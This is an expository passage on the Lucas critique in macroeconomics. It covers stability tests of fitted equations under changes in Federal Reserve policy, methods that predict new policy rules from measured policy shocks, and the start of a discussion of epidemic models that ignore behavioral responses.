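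A break in an equation does not prove the critique, since changes in technology, oil prices or the law can also break equations. An equation that passes a stability test has been shown to hold only for the policies in the sample, a point Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) stress in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, a working paper they revised and published in 2003. Those policy changes may have been too small to matter. A wage equation that held when inflation rose from 2 to 4 percent may still fail at 40 percent.

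### The Keynesians ask for evidence

The economists whose models Lucas attacked wanted evidence that his argument mattered in practice. Alan Blinder complained that anyone in America could end a conversation by screaming "Lucas critique!" Goutsmedt and colleagues describe an exchange of letters between Stanley Fischer and Lucas about the evidence. Fischer had written that the critique triumphed without detailed empirical support. Lucas replied in 1981 that there was "a mountain of evidence", and Fischer answered that Lucas had given examples rather than demonstrations.

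Blinder tested a Phillips curve that uses past inflation as a proxy for expected inflation. If higher inflation in the 1970s had changed how people form expectations, the weights on past inflation should have shifted. In a later version of the test, with data from 1955 to 1987, Blinder found no statistically significant change. Blanchard had likewise found little change in the curve during the Volcker disinflation, but warned that the lack of change might mean only that expectations had little effect on wages.

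Robert Gordon and Stephen King (1982) ran Chow tests on data for 1954 to 1980 to check whether policy had changed. They found a break in the growth of the money supply at the start of 1967, but none in their inflation equation. They therefore saw no strong reason to expect the output lost in reducing inflation to change, and estimated it at 4.3 for each point of disinflation. Later work found that the actual loss under Volcker was close to what economists had estimated in the late 1970s. Bennett McCallum objected that the public may not have believed the new policy.

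Gordon and King's results also show that a Chow test can be slow to detect a break. When they used only data up to 1972, the test did not find the 1967 break in money growth, even though the sample included more than five years of data after the break.

The Keynesians had another explanation for the simultaneous rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Otto Eckstein ran a large commercial model of the American economy, the DRI model, through scenarios such as looser monetary policy, a devaluation of the dollar and an energy crisis. Only the energy crisis raised both inflation and unemployment, as had happened in the data. Lawrence Klein got a similar result from the Wharton model with food and fuel price shocks. These simulations are good evidence that oil and food prices were important. But a conventional simulation keeps the behavioral coefficients fixed, so it cannot show whether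 people's behavior changed as well.

In a 1982 letter to Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether unstable coefficients made the models seriously unreliable for judging policy from the question of whether they had caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. Eckstein and Klein may have been right about the forecast errors, but that would not make their models reliable for predicting the effects of a new policy rule.

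### Few tests and mixed results

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that had cited Lucas's paper over the previous two decades. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Ericsson and Irons classified each article as theoretical, empirical or mixed, and recorded whether it discussed Lucas's argument in substance, mentioned it in passing or assumed it was valid. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Their own test, on British money demand, rejected it, and they reported that many other studies had rejected it for other relations.

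Supporting evidence was lacking partly because few people had looked for it. Estrella and Fuhrer cite the same survey to show how hard it was to find careful, formal tests of any kind of model. The contrary evidence came largely from tests of super exogeneity, which later work found to be weak in samples of realistic length.

Two early measurements had suggested the problem could be large. Anderson (1978), in *Rational Expectations Forecasts From Nonrational Models*, took two existing models, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and one the Federal Reserve had developed with MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. Anderson assumed that the people in them had rational expectations, and simulated policies that kept the money supply growing at different constant rates. The results indicated that the problem Lucas identified "may be of great quantitative importance". Because Anderson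 assumed rational expectations, the results are not evidence that people have them.

In *The Quantitative Significance of the Lucas Critique*, Miller and Roberds (1987) estimated a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each variable from past values of all the variables. Economists had proposed using such models to forecast the economy under alternative paths for policy. Miller and Roberds found that the coefficients shifted significantly and the method performed worse after two apparent changes in the policy rule.

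In a comment on the article, Hamilton (1991) replied that this need not involve expectations. Each equation of a vector autoregression combines the behavior of households, firms, banks and the government, so it can shift when any of them changes, even if nobody looks ahead. Hamilton added that errors can accumulate in long simulations of such models until it is hard to tell whether anything has changed.

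### Forward-looking models can break too

Lucas's followers expected models with deep parameters and rational expectations to stay more stable than older models when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer compared the two kinds on American data for 1966 to 1997. Their backward-looking model explains inflation and output by past values. Their forward-looking model uses a Phillips curve and a spending equation that other economists had derived from optimizing behavior. In another version of this model, shocks persist for several quarters.

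They let the Federal Reserve's rule change at the break and tested whether the inflation and output equations changed too. The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least this large if those equations had stayed the same:

| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
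| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

The backward-looking model passed and both forward-looking ones failed. The simplest forward-looking model also predicted inflation very badly. After 1979, its one-quarter predictions had a correlation of −0.90 with actual inflation, compared with 0.93 for the backward-looking model.

The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests. The simple forward-looking model failed only because its constants shifted; its other coefficients passed the test. For the version with persistent shocks, the p-value of 0.0015 relies on a large-sample approximation, and it rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer simulated samples of realistic length. When they searched for the most likely break date instead of choosing one in advance, the backward-looking model also failed, with a break in 1983 and a p-value of about 0.02.

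These results support Cogley's point that the parameters of a misspecified structural model can shift with policy, so economists have to test structural models as carefully as old-fashioned ones. The results do not show that people ignore policy.

### How much the Federal Reserve changed

Most of these tests depend on the change in American monetary policy around 1980. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, a working paper published in revised form in 2005, compared three estimates of it. One is by John Taylor and another by Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler. For the third, Rudebusch estimated a rule of Estrella and Fuhrer's on two separate periods. The table shows how many points the interest rate eventually rises when inflation or the output gap is 1 point higher:

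| Estimate | Periods | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1960–1979 and 1987–1997 | 0.81, then 1.53 | 0.25, then 0.77 |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1960–1979 and 1979–1996 | 0.86, then 2.62 | 0.34, then 0.83 |
| Rudebusch, with Estrella and Fuhrer's rule | 1966–1980 and 1980–1996 | 1.46, then 1.88 | 1.03, then 0.46 |

When the response to inflation is below 1, as with the estimate of 0.81, the interest rate rises by less than inflation does. Borrowing therefore becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, which encourages more spending and more inflation. When the response is above 1, as with the estimate of 1.53, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms and spending slows.

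All three estimates show a stronger response to inflation after about 1980, but they differ on its size and on whether the response to output rose or fell. Formal tests do not always detect the change. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) obtained p-values between 0.05 and 0.26 for a break in the rule in 1979, depending on the test and the form of the rule.

### A simulated Lucas critique that the test misses

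Economists thus had evidence that the policy rule had changed and that backward-looking models had stayed fairly stable. The critique seemed to imply that the two findings could not both be true. Rudebusch checked this by simulating economies in which the critique holds by construction and testing whether an economist would detect instability in the backward-looking models.

Inflation in these economies follows

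inflation = f × expected inflation over the coming year + (1 − f) × past inflation + 0.13 × last quarter's output gap + a shock

The number f is the weight people put on the future. Output likewise depends partly on expected output and partly on past output. A real interest rate that is 1 point higher lowers output by 0.09 percent in the next quarter. Rudebusch took most of these numbers from estimates on American data. Because economists disagree about how forward-looking people are, Rudebusch used three versions, with f at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and the weight on expected output at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, respectively. Rudebusch considered the last version implausible and included it as an extreme case.

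Rudebusch ran each simulation for 120 quarters under an early policy rule and then 120 under a later one. Nobody expects the change, but everyone understands it immediately and believes it is permanent. He then fitted a popular backward-looking model to the simulated data and ran a Chow test at the true date of the change. These assumptions make a break easier to find than it would be in reality, where people learn slowly and economists are unsure of the date.

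The table shows how often the test rejected stability at the 5 percent level in 5,000 samples:

| Rule change and equation | Modestly forward-looking | Very forward-looking | Extremely forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, output | 6.1% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Taylor, inflation | 4.6% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler, output | 8.8% | 15.8% | 7.5% |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler, inflation | 4.9% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
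| Estrella and Fuhrer, output | 7.6% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Estrella and Fuhrer, inflation | 4.8% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

The test's median detection rate was 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent false-alarm rate expected if nothing had changed. Even in the most favorable cases, it missed the break more than 84 percent of the time. More forward-looking behavior does not always make the break easier to find. In the most forward-looking version, inflation and output return to normal so quickly under any rule that the choice of rule makes little difference to the fitted equations.

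The coefficients changed little because interest rates have only a small effect on spending in these economies. In a simpler version of the model, the coefficients have exact formulas. With a very forward-looking public, raising the central bank's response to inflation from 1.1 to 2.5 lowers the coefficient on last period's output gap from 0.87 to 0.84. The formula for this coefficient multiplies the bank's response to inflation by the sensitivity of output to interest rates, which is 0.1. Doubling that sensitivity roughly doubles the change, and the coefficient then falls from 0.82 to 0.76.

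Rudebusch concluded that the stability of backward-looking models is compatible with both the critique and the known changes in policy. But three choices in the experiment make the breaks smaller or harder to find:

- Taylor's early rule and that of Clarida, Galí and Gertler respond to inflation by less than 1, which makes the simulated economies unstable. Rudebusch raised both responses to 1.1, and raised the later ones to 2.1 and 3.4 to keep the gap. The simulations therefore leave out the kind of weak policy that these economists think the Federal Reserve followed in the 1970s.
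- The equations have no constants. If the Federal Reserve aimed for lower inflation after 1979, the constant in the inflation equation should have shifted. Rudebusch called this an obvious effect of the critique and did not consider it.
- Output responds weakly to interest rates. When Rudebusch raised the sensitivity from 0.09 to 0.2, the test detected the break in up to 45 percent of samples.

A sensitivity of 0.2 is high compared with most estimates, although Rudebusch noted that many economists believe spending responds more to interest rates than the data suggest. The missing constants seem the most serious limitation, because Friedman, Phelps and Lucas were arguing about lasting changes in average inflation. The result is good evidence that fitted equations can stay nearly unchanged when the strength of the central bank's responses changes, but it does not cover a government that permanently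 raises inflation. Rudebusch also warned that a model may stay stable through past policy changes and still be unsuitable for judging rules unlike those already tried.

### Why a real break can go undetected

A year before Rudebusch's working paper, Jesper Lindé had found more support for the critique, also using simulated data. Equations for consumption and money demand shifted significantly when the policy rule changed. Lindé also found that the test of super exogeneity is seriously flawed in small samples and tends to miss such shifts, so studies that used it may have wrongly rejected the critique. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's artificial economy imitated real business cycles badly, and that its central bank set the money supply instead of an interest rate. These objections are reasons to doubt the size of Lindé's shifts, but they do not address his point that a test can miss real shifts.

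Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found another reason why tests miss these shifts. They simulated a three-equation New Keynesian model of the kind described earlier, in which the central bank's response to inflation rises from 0.4 to 1.5. They ran it 20,000 times, with 82 quarters under the weak rule and 61 under the strong one, similar to the American samples economists use.

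With a response of 0.4, the interest rate rises too little to stop an expected burst of inflation from causing actual inflation. Many paths are then compatible with rational expectations, the situation Farmer described, and shocks have larger and longer-lasting effects. When the bank switches to the strong rule, the standard deviation of inflation falls by 67 percent. The errors of a fitted backward-looking model also shrink, from 1.55 to 0.65 for inflation and from 1.79 to 0.88 for output.

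The Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods. When the first period has larger swings, it dominates the single equation for the whole sample, which then fits the first period well and the second badly. Even a bad fit produces only small errors in the calm second period, and the test compares them with an average that the first period dominates. The test can therefore miss a break that would be obvious in the calm data. For inflation, with the figures above, the average squared error is about 3.7 times as large as in the calm period.

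A corrected test divides the data in each period by the typical size of that period's errors. The table shows how often each test detected the break, after Lubik and Surico had adjusted both to give false alarms 5 percent of the time:

| Equation | Chow test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% |
| Central bank's rule | 91% | 94% |

The correction makes the test about five times as likely to find a break in the behavioral equations. In the first column, the Chow test nearly always finds the change in the policy rule but hardly ever finds its effects, a result that a researcher could mistake for evidence against the critique. The simulations weaken Rudebusch's argument that the tests must have adequate power because they detect breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several structural models, since a test can easily detect a change in the rule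 and still miss the response to it.

The corrected test still misses the break in inflation more than half the time. With 150 quarters under each rule, it detects the inflation break in 78 percent of samples but the output break in only 12 percent. Lubik and Surico suggest that, for output, the policy change may have been modest in the sense of Leeper and Zha (2003), too small to alter people's behavior detectably.

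Their result depends partly on the weak rule. When they raised the central bank's response from 1.5 to 2.5 instead, errors changed much less, and the corrected test found the break in inflation 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the Chow test. This policy change is closer to those in Rudebusch's experiment, where every rule responded to inflation by more than 1. Their model also leaves out past inflation and output, and Rudebusch considered such purely forward-looking behavior implausible. The two studies therefore differ less over the tests than over what the Federal Reserve did in the 1970s and how far ahead people look.

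Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The Chow test found no break in the equations for output or inflation. A version that allows for unequal error variances found breaks in both equations and in the Federal Reserve's rule. The most likely break dates were the third quarter of 1980 for the rule, the second quarter of 1981 for inflation and the second quarter of 1983 for output.

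The order of events fits Lucas's argument well, since the new rule came first and behavior changed within three years. But this is only one episode, and oil prices also moved sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A test for a break cannot show which event caused it. It is also uncertain whether policy made the economy calmer, since the shocks themselves may have become smaller. Lubik and Surico argue against this explanation because inflation became less persistent in the data, and smaller shocks alone do not produce that change in their model.

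### Movement, detection and importance

The disagreement involves three separate questions: whether the coefficients changed, whether the test could have detected a change, and whether any change mattered for the choice of policy.

Estimated coefficients for the American economy have very probably changed. Economists now routinely allow the size of errors to vary over time, and they search for breaks instead of assuming a date. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, cite a series of studies as compelling evidence that the New Keynesian Phillips curve flattened or otherwise changed over time. They also cite evidence that the response of interest rates to inflation and output changed several times. They warn that a test at a chosen date, such as the appointment of a new Federal Reserve chair, can be significant because of a change at another date.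 They recommend calculating the threshold for rejection by bootstrap, which means generating many artificial samples from an equation fitted without a break. These methods make it more likely that a reported break is real, but they do not show that policy caused it.

A failure to find a break means little until we know how large a break the test could have found. In Rudebusch's very forward-looking economy, the average coefficient on last quarter's output gap is 1.06 under Taylor's early rule and 0.98 under the later one. With 120 quarters of data, each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.13. An economist would need about 600 years of data under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08 from this coefficient alone.

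A difference that small may not matter for next year's forecast. Rudebusch compared how the fitted models respond to shocks and found only small differences between those estimated under different rules. But small changes in coefficients can matter much more for a lasting policy. In the same economy, the fitted inflation equation has weights on past inflation that add up to 0.89 under Taylor's early rule and 0.79 under the later one, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.20 on the output gap. An official could use these averages to work out the price of keeping output 1 percent above normal forever:

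- With the early data, 0.27 / (1 − 0.89), or about 2.5 points of extra inflation.
- With the later data, 0.20 / (1 − 0.79), or about 1 point.

Both answers are wrong because the simulated economy has no permanent trade-off, so inflation would keep rising for as long as the boom lasted. The estimated rise in inflation from the boom more than halves when the policy rule changes, yet the Chow test detects a break in this inflation equation in only 8.6 percent of samples.

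The opposite can also happen. In Cogley and Yagihashi's experiments, parameters shifted but central banks still chose good policies. A test for a break measures how well an equation fits, but a policymaker needs to know whether the error would change the ranking of the options. A stable backward-looking model may be good enough for a central bank choosing between two moderate interest rate rules, but the same model could pass every available test and still be dangerous to rely on if the bank is thinking of raising average inflation permanently.

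## Predicting a new policy rule from past policy surprises

A central bank that trusts neither its fitted equations nor its structural model can instead use evidence from past policy surprises. It sometimes sets interest rates higher or lower than its usual rule implies, and economists can measure what happens next. Under certain conditions, they can combine these measurements to predict the effects of a rule the bank has never followed.

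### Measuring a surprise

The usual tool is the vector autoregression, which Christopher Sims brought into macroeconomics in 1980. With only an interest rate, i, and inflation, π, it looks like this:

i(t) = a × i(t−1) + b × π(t−1) + error

π(t) = c × i(t−1) + d × π(t−1) + error

Economists estimate the four coefficients by regression, without a theory of what households and firms want. To trace the effect of a policy shock, they add 1 to the error in the first equation and run both equations forward.

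The first error contains more than policy shocks. If oil prices jump and the bank raises its rate in the same month, the error includes the bank's reaction to the news. Economists therefore need an assumption to separate policy shocks from such reactions. They often list the policy variable first, which assumes that policy does not react to the other variables within the period. Pala (2026) showed in *Control VAR* that this can mislead badly when policy responds to the economy. American states extend unemployment benefits in recessions, and in a vector autoregression the extensions appear to lower unemployment sharply. But unemployment fell almost as much in states that never extended benefits. When Pala used those states for comparison, the estimated effect was close to zero.

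Economists have built better measures of monetary policy surprises. Christina and David Romer took the Federal Reserve's rate decisions and removed the part that the Fed's own forecasts could explain. Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi used the jumps in financial markets around the Fed's announcements.

### Surprises that people would not notice

Even a perfectly measured surprise shows only how people respond while they believe the old rule still applies. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked how far a central bank can depart from its usual behavior before people conclude that the rule has changed. They called an intervention modest if it stays within that limit.

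They separated two effects. The direct effect is what the fitted equations predict if beliefs about the regime stay fixed. The expectations-formation effect is the additional change that occurs because people revise those beliefs, which is the part Lucas was concerned about. To judge whether an intervention is modest, they divide its direct effect by the typical size of such effects under the current rule. Let C(s) be the effect on output, s months later, of a policy shock of one standard deviation. For planned shocks e(1) to e(K), the statistic is

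[C(K−1) × e(1) + … + C(0) × e(K)] / √[C(0)² + … + C(K−1)²]

An absolute value near 2 or above is a warning. If every shock has the same lasting effect, K shocks of e standard deviations each produce a value of e × √K. A single shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation is unremarkable, but 48 of them in a row produce a value of 4.6.

Leeper and Zha tested the statistic in a model economy where money growth switches between a low and a high regime. People see money growth and work out the probability of each regime. The table shows the effects on output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect:

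| Average money growth in the two regimes | Policy shocks | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 13% | 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 3% and 13% | 8 standard deviations for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 6.4% and 9.4% | 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3.32 | −0.06 |
| 6.4% and 9.4% | 8 standard deviations for 4 months | 0.19 | −0.05 |

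The shocks add up to the same total in every row. In the first row, people become almost certain that the regime has changed, and the fitted equations predict a large rise in output that does not occur. In the second, the enormous shocks change people's beliefs at once, but those beliefs change back when the shocks stop. The fitted equations are unreliable for the first few months and nearly right after four years. In the third, the statistic is well above 2, but this is a false alarm. The prediction is accurate because the persistent shocks do not look like the other regime. Leeper and Zha therefore treat a high value as a reason to distrust the forecast, not as proof that it is wrong. The statistic can also fail to detect a problem if people were already unsure about the regime.

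Leeper and Zha then applied the statistic to American data. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.20 percent. Holding it there for four years would have required ever larger shocks, giving a statistic of −7.09 for output and 6.69 for unemployment. Central banks often publish forecasts that assume a constant interest rate, and over several years such forecasts can go far beyond what past surprises can support.

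Smaller policy choices passed the test and still changed the forecasts considerably. Leeper and Zha compared the path the Federal Reserve followed from October 1990 to January 1991 with one on which it raised the rate to 8.95 percent. The tighter path increased the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 from 27 to 53 percent. It also increased the estimated chance that inflation would stay below 5.5 percent in both 1992 and 1993, from 36 to 57 percent. The statistic stayed between -1.5 and 1.5 throughout.

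Beyond the limit, an economist needs a model of how people's beliefs change, which ordinary structural models do not always provide. Harrison (2014), at the Bank of England, argued that simulations of announced interest rate paths in rational expectations models should have to pass the same test, because most of those models allow for only one regime.

### Imitating a new rule

Leeper and Zha's method is limited to policies that people would not recognize as a new rule. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found a way to use policy shocks to study a new rule that everyone understands. They make two main assumptions:

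- The economy is linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect, in booms and slumps alike.
- Policy affects people only through the current and expected path of the instrument, such as the interest rate. If they expect 4 percent now and 5 percent next quarter, they behave the same way whether a rule or a surprise announcement produces that path.

Under these assumptions, an economist can find the path that the new rule would produce and imitate it with departures from the old rule that are all announced today.

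A two-quarter example shows how. It uses the three-equation New Keynesian model described earlier, with β, σ and κ set to 1 to simplify the arithmetic. A cost shock adds 1 point to inflation in each of two quarters and then disappears. Under the old rule, the bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. It is considering a new rule that would raise the rate by 3 points instead.

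The economist does not know the model, but has measured three sets of responses under the old rule, in percentage points:

| Shock | Interest rate, first quarter | Interest rate, second quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost shock | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Policy shock of 1 for the first quarter | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Policy shock of 1 for the second quarter, announced in the first | −0.72 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.40 |

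In the last row, firms learn of the coming rate increase and immediately raise prices by less, so the old rule lowers the interest rate in the first quarter.

Let v₀ be the size of the immediate policy shock and v₁ the size of the announced one. The economist chooses them so that the interest rate equals 3 times inflation in both quarters:

0.72 + 0.40v₀ − 0.72v₁ = 3 × (0.48 − 0.40v₀ − 0.48v₁)

0.60 + 0.40v₁ = 3 × (0.40 − 0.40v₁)

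The solution is v₀ = 0.281 and v₁ = 0.375. Adding the responses gives exactly the outcome that the model itself produces under the new rule:

| | Interest rate, first quarter | Interest rate, second quarter | Inflation, first quarter | Inflation, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| New rule | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| One surprise each quarter | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

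The last row uses an older method, which Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995 and which needs only the immediate policy shock. In the first quarter the economist picks a shock of 0.45, which makes the interest rate 3 times inflation, and in the second quarter another surprise does the same. The new rule holds in both quarters, but in the first quarter people still expect the old rule to return in the second. They expect inflation of 0.40 when they should expect 0.25, so they raise prices too much. The method therefore predicts that the interest rate will start at 0.90, higher than under the old rule. It would really start lower than under the old rule, at 0.56, because people would expect the second increase and raise prices less in the first quarter.

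The general version has the same form. Let x be the predicted path of outcomes after some shock under the old rule, and z the predicted path of the instrument. The matrices Rₓ and R_z hold the measured responses to policy shocks, with one column for each date at which a shock could take effect. The new rule requires Aₓx + A_z z = 0, where the matrices Aₓ and A_z contain its parameters. The economist finds the list of shocks, v, that solves

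Aₓ(x + Rₓv) + A_z(z + R_z v) = 0

and then reads off the outcomes, x + Rₓv.

A solution exists because the bank could produce the path under the new rule by keeping the old rule and announcing the right departures from it. Each departure is the difference between the rates the two rules would set on that path. In the example, first-quarter inflation is 0.1875, so the old rule would set the rate at 0.28125, while the new rule sets it at 0.5625. The difference is v₀. In the second quarter, the old rule would set the rate at 0.375 and the new rule sets it at 0.75, which gives v₁. If the bank announced these two departures, people would expect the same interest rates as under the new rule and make the same choices. McKay and Wolf also assume that each rule leads to only one outcome, so the economy would have to follow the same path.

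The economist doesn't need to know the old rule. It may even have changed during the sample, as the Federal Reserve's did around 1980, as long as households and firms respond to a given path of interest rates in the same way throughout. But people have to understand and believe the new rule from the first day, a condition Lucas also placed on his own forecasts.

### Two measured shocks instead of hundreds

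Predicting the effects of a rule that people expect to last for decades requires knowing the responses to policy shocks at hundreds of future dates, but economists have measured the responses to only a few kinds of shock. McKay and Wolf therefore use least squares to choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule. If the economist in the example had only the immediate shock, the best choice would be a shock of 0.45. The new rule would hold in the first quarter, but in the second it would require a rate of 1.20 when people expect 0.60. The result would correctly describe a central bank that surprises people once and then returns to its old rule, and the gap of 0.60 measures how far that is from following the new rule.

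McKay and Wolf used the Romers' shocks, which move interest rates briefly, and those of Gertler and Karadi, which move them more gradually. With American data for 1969 to 2007, they studied how the economy would have responded to a shock to investment technology under several policy rules. By combining the two kinds of shock, they could very closely imitate a target for national income in current dollars. They could not imitate a constant interest rate, because the best combination still cut the rate too much in the first quarters.

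They also asked how much better the Federal Reserve could have done on average. They assumed that it cared equally about the output gap and a weighted average of current and past inflation. McKay and Wolf's 2023 supplement gives the results as standard deviations in percent, with the range that reflects uncertainty about the measured responses:

| | Actual policy | Best policy using the two shocks | Range |
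|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap | 1.52 | 1.27 | 1.06 to 1.44 |
| Inflation | 1.69 | 1.38 | 1.27 to 1.53 |
| Interest rate | 2.68 | 2.12 | 1.73 to 2.62 |

McKay and Wolf considered these gains moderate. A better policy may exist among the interest rate paths that nobody has measured, so the figures are a lower limit on the possible gains.

### Filling the gap with a model

Structural models are one way to get the missing responses. Caravello, McKay and Wolf introduced an approach of this kind in a September 2024 paper, *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*. The current version, *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (2026), fits four models to the measured effects of short-lived interest rate changes, then uses them only to predict the effects of longer-lived or more distant changes. The models need no assumptions about the old policy rule or about which shocks cause recessions.

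They applied the method to American data for 1960 to 2019, with a central bank that dislikes inflation, output gaps and abrupt changes in its interest rate equally. The table shows how volatile each variable would have been:

| | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Measured shocks only | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
| With a one-household model | 1.67 | 1.80 | 3.75 |
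| With a model of many different households | 1.63 | 1.77 | 3.50 |
| One household, short-sighted price and wage setters | 1.68 | 1.58 | 3.69 |
| Many households, short-sighted price and wage setters | 1.67 | 1.54 | 3.53 |

Caravello and colleagues regard the results with and without the models as relatively close. Both sets of results imply that policy could have made output much steadier, but the estimated fall in output volatility is 29 percent using the measured shocks alone and 41 to 49 percent using the models. The results also differ on whether the interest rate would have had to move more.

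The choice of model matters much more for a lasting policy. Caravello and colleagues considered what the Federal Reserve could have done after the summer of 2021, when forecasts showed inflation persisting. In the two standard models, it could have lowered inflation immediately by promising higher interest rates later, with little or no short-run loss of output. In the models with short-sighted price and wage setters, people multiply the weight they give a future event by 0.65 for each quarter until it happens. A rate increase four years away then gets about a thousandth of the weight of one today, so the promise achieves little.

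All four models fit the measured responses to policy surprises about equally well, and those responses contain very little information about how short-sighted people are. The prediction for a new policy rule therefore depends on an assumption about how people form expectations. Whether the model has one household or many hardly affects the prediction, probably because each version must first match the same measured responses.

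### Economies the method does not cover

If the economy is nonlinear, the effect of a policy shock depends on its size and on what has happened before. McKay and Wolf show that their argument still works in principle, but the economist would need to know the effects of shocks of every size, at every date and after every possible history, which no data set could supply. A nonlinear policy rule is easier to handle. For example, a central bank might be unable to cut its interest rate below zero, and the method can include that limit as long as households and firms respond linearly to the resulting path of the rate.

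Linearity also rules out policies that move the economy's long-run averages. The method can compare two ways of responding to inflation around a 2 percent target, but McKay and Wolf do not expect it to work for a change in the target itself. The original dispute over lasting inflation therefore still requires structural models. A large change in how policy responds is less of a problem. A 2024 draft of *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* points out that shocks measured while the central bank controls inflation can be used to study a switch to fiscal dominance, in which the government's budget comes first and monetary policy adjusts to it. This holds only in models that meet the two assumptions.

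The second assumption fails when people use policy to interpret what they see. The main example is Lucas's supply model, in which sellers see only their own price. Suppose a new rule responds to output, and this cuts the variance of unexpected inflation from 1 to 0.25. With the numbers used earlier, each point of unexpected inflation then raises output by 0.47 percent instead of 0.4. No combination of shocks under the old rule can reproduce this, because sellers now respond differently to a given surprise. The same problem could arise wherever people treat an interest rate decision as a clue to what the central bank knows.

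The method is compatible with many other departures from standard theory. People may discount the distant future or receive news late, as long as the new rule doesn't change how they do so. If they would pay closer attention under the new rule, the measured responses no longer apply.

### From predicting a policy to choosing one

Some officials want to know what would happen if they raised interest rates three months earlier, rather than how a rule would perform. Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, answers such questions with local projections, which are separate regressions for the outcome one month later, two months later and so on. Wang proved that these regressions give the same answer as any vector autoregression or linearized structural model with the same measured responses, provided that the economy is linear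 and policy shocks leave people's behavioral relations unchanged.

An economist who accepts those conditions therefore doesn't need to settle which model is right. But agreement between the methods is not evidence that the conditions hold, because all the methods would fail if people changed their behavior. Wang's main version uses a new surprise each month. Wang concedes that large, persistent surprises in the same direction may lead people to suspect a new regime, and offers a version with announced paths for such cases. That version usually requires more kinds of measured shock.

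In one application, Wang moved the start of the Federal Reserve's post-pandemic tightening from February 2022 to November 2021. Inflation fell further, but output fell more and took longer to recover.

Officials also have to decide how far to trust an uncertain estimate. Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, and each 1-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by an estimated 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.5. An official who treats the estimate as exact will raise the rate by 4 points. One who minimizes the expected squared miss, taking the uncertainty into account, will raise it by

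2 × 0.5 / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2 points

The expected squared miss is 4 for the first official and 2 for the second. It would also be 4 if the bank did nothing, so treating the estimate as certain is no better on average than not acting at all.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* extends this reasoning to whole paths of interest rates. In simulations based on American data, cautious choices of the second kind had lower expected losses for at least 95 percent of the parameter values tried. Treating estimates as exact typically led to an avoidable loss almost 8 times as large as that of the cautious choices when policy worked through repeated surprises, and 3 times as large when the bank announced its path in advance.

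The paper then considers an official at the start of 2006 who must plan interest rates for eight quarters. If the bank relies on surprises, both approaches recommend much tighter policy than the Federal Reserve chose, though the cautious path is smoother and more moderate. Either path would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which the paper notes is less credible. Announcing the path avoids that problem, but the calculation then depends on only three measured kinds of shock. The cautious approach still recommends moderate tightening followed by easing, while the advice based on exact estimates changes in both shape and direction.

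## Epidemic models that left out people's own precautions

Lucas's argument applies to any model that treats people's behavior as constant. Epidemic models are a useful comparison with economic ones because part of what they describe, the infectiousness of the virus, does stay constant when a government closes restaurants. But people who hear that the hospitals are full may stop eating out before the government closes anything.

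### A contact rate that stays fixed

The basic epidemic model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. Later versions added a great deal of detail but usually left out behavioral responses, as the Cleveland Fed's *Modeling Behavioral Responses to COVID-19* points out. The model divides the population into S, the share who can still catch the disease, I, the share who are infectious, and R, the share who have recovered or died. Each day they change as follows:

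change in S = −c × p × S × I

change in I = c × p × S × I − γ × I

change in R = γ × I

Here c is the number of contacts a person has each day, p is the chance that a contact with an infectious person passes on the disease, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day. If people are infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1. The basic reproduction number, R₀ = c × p / γ, is the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally.

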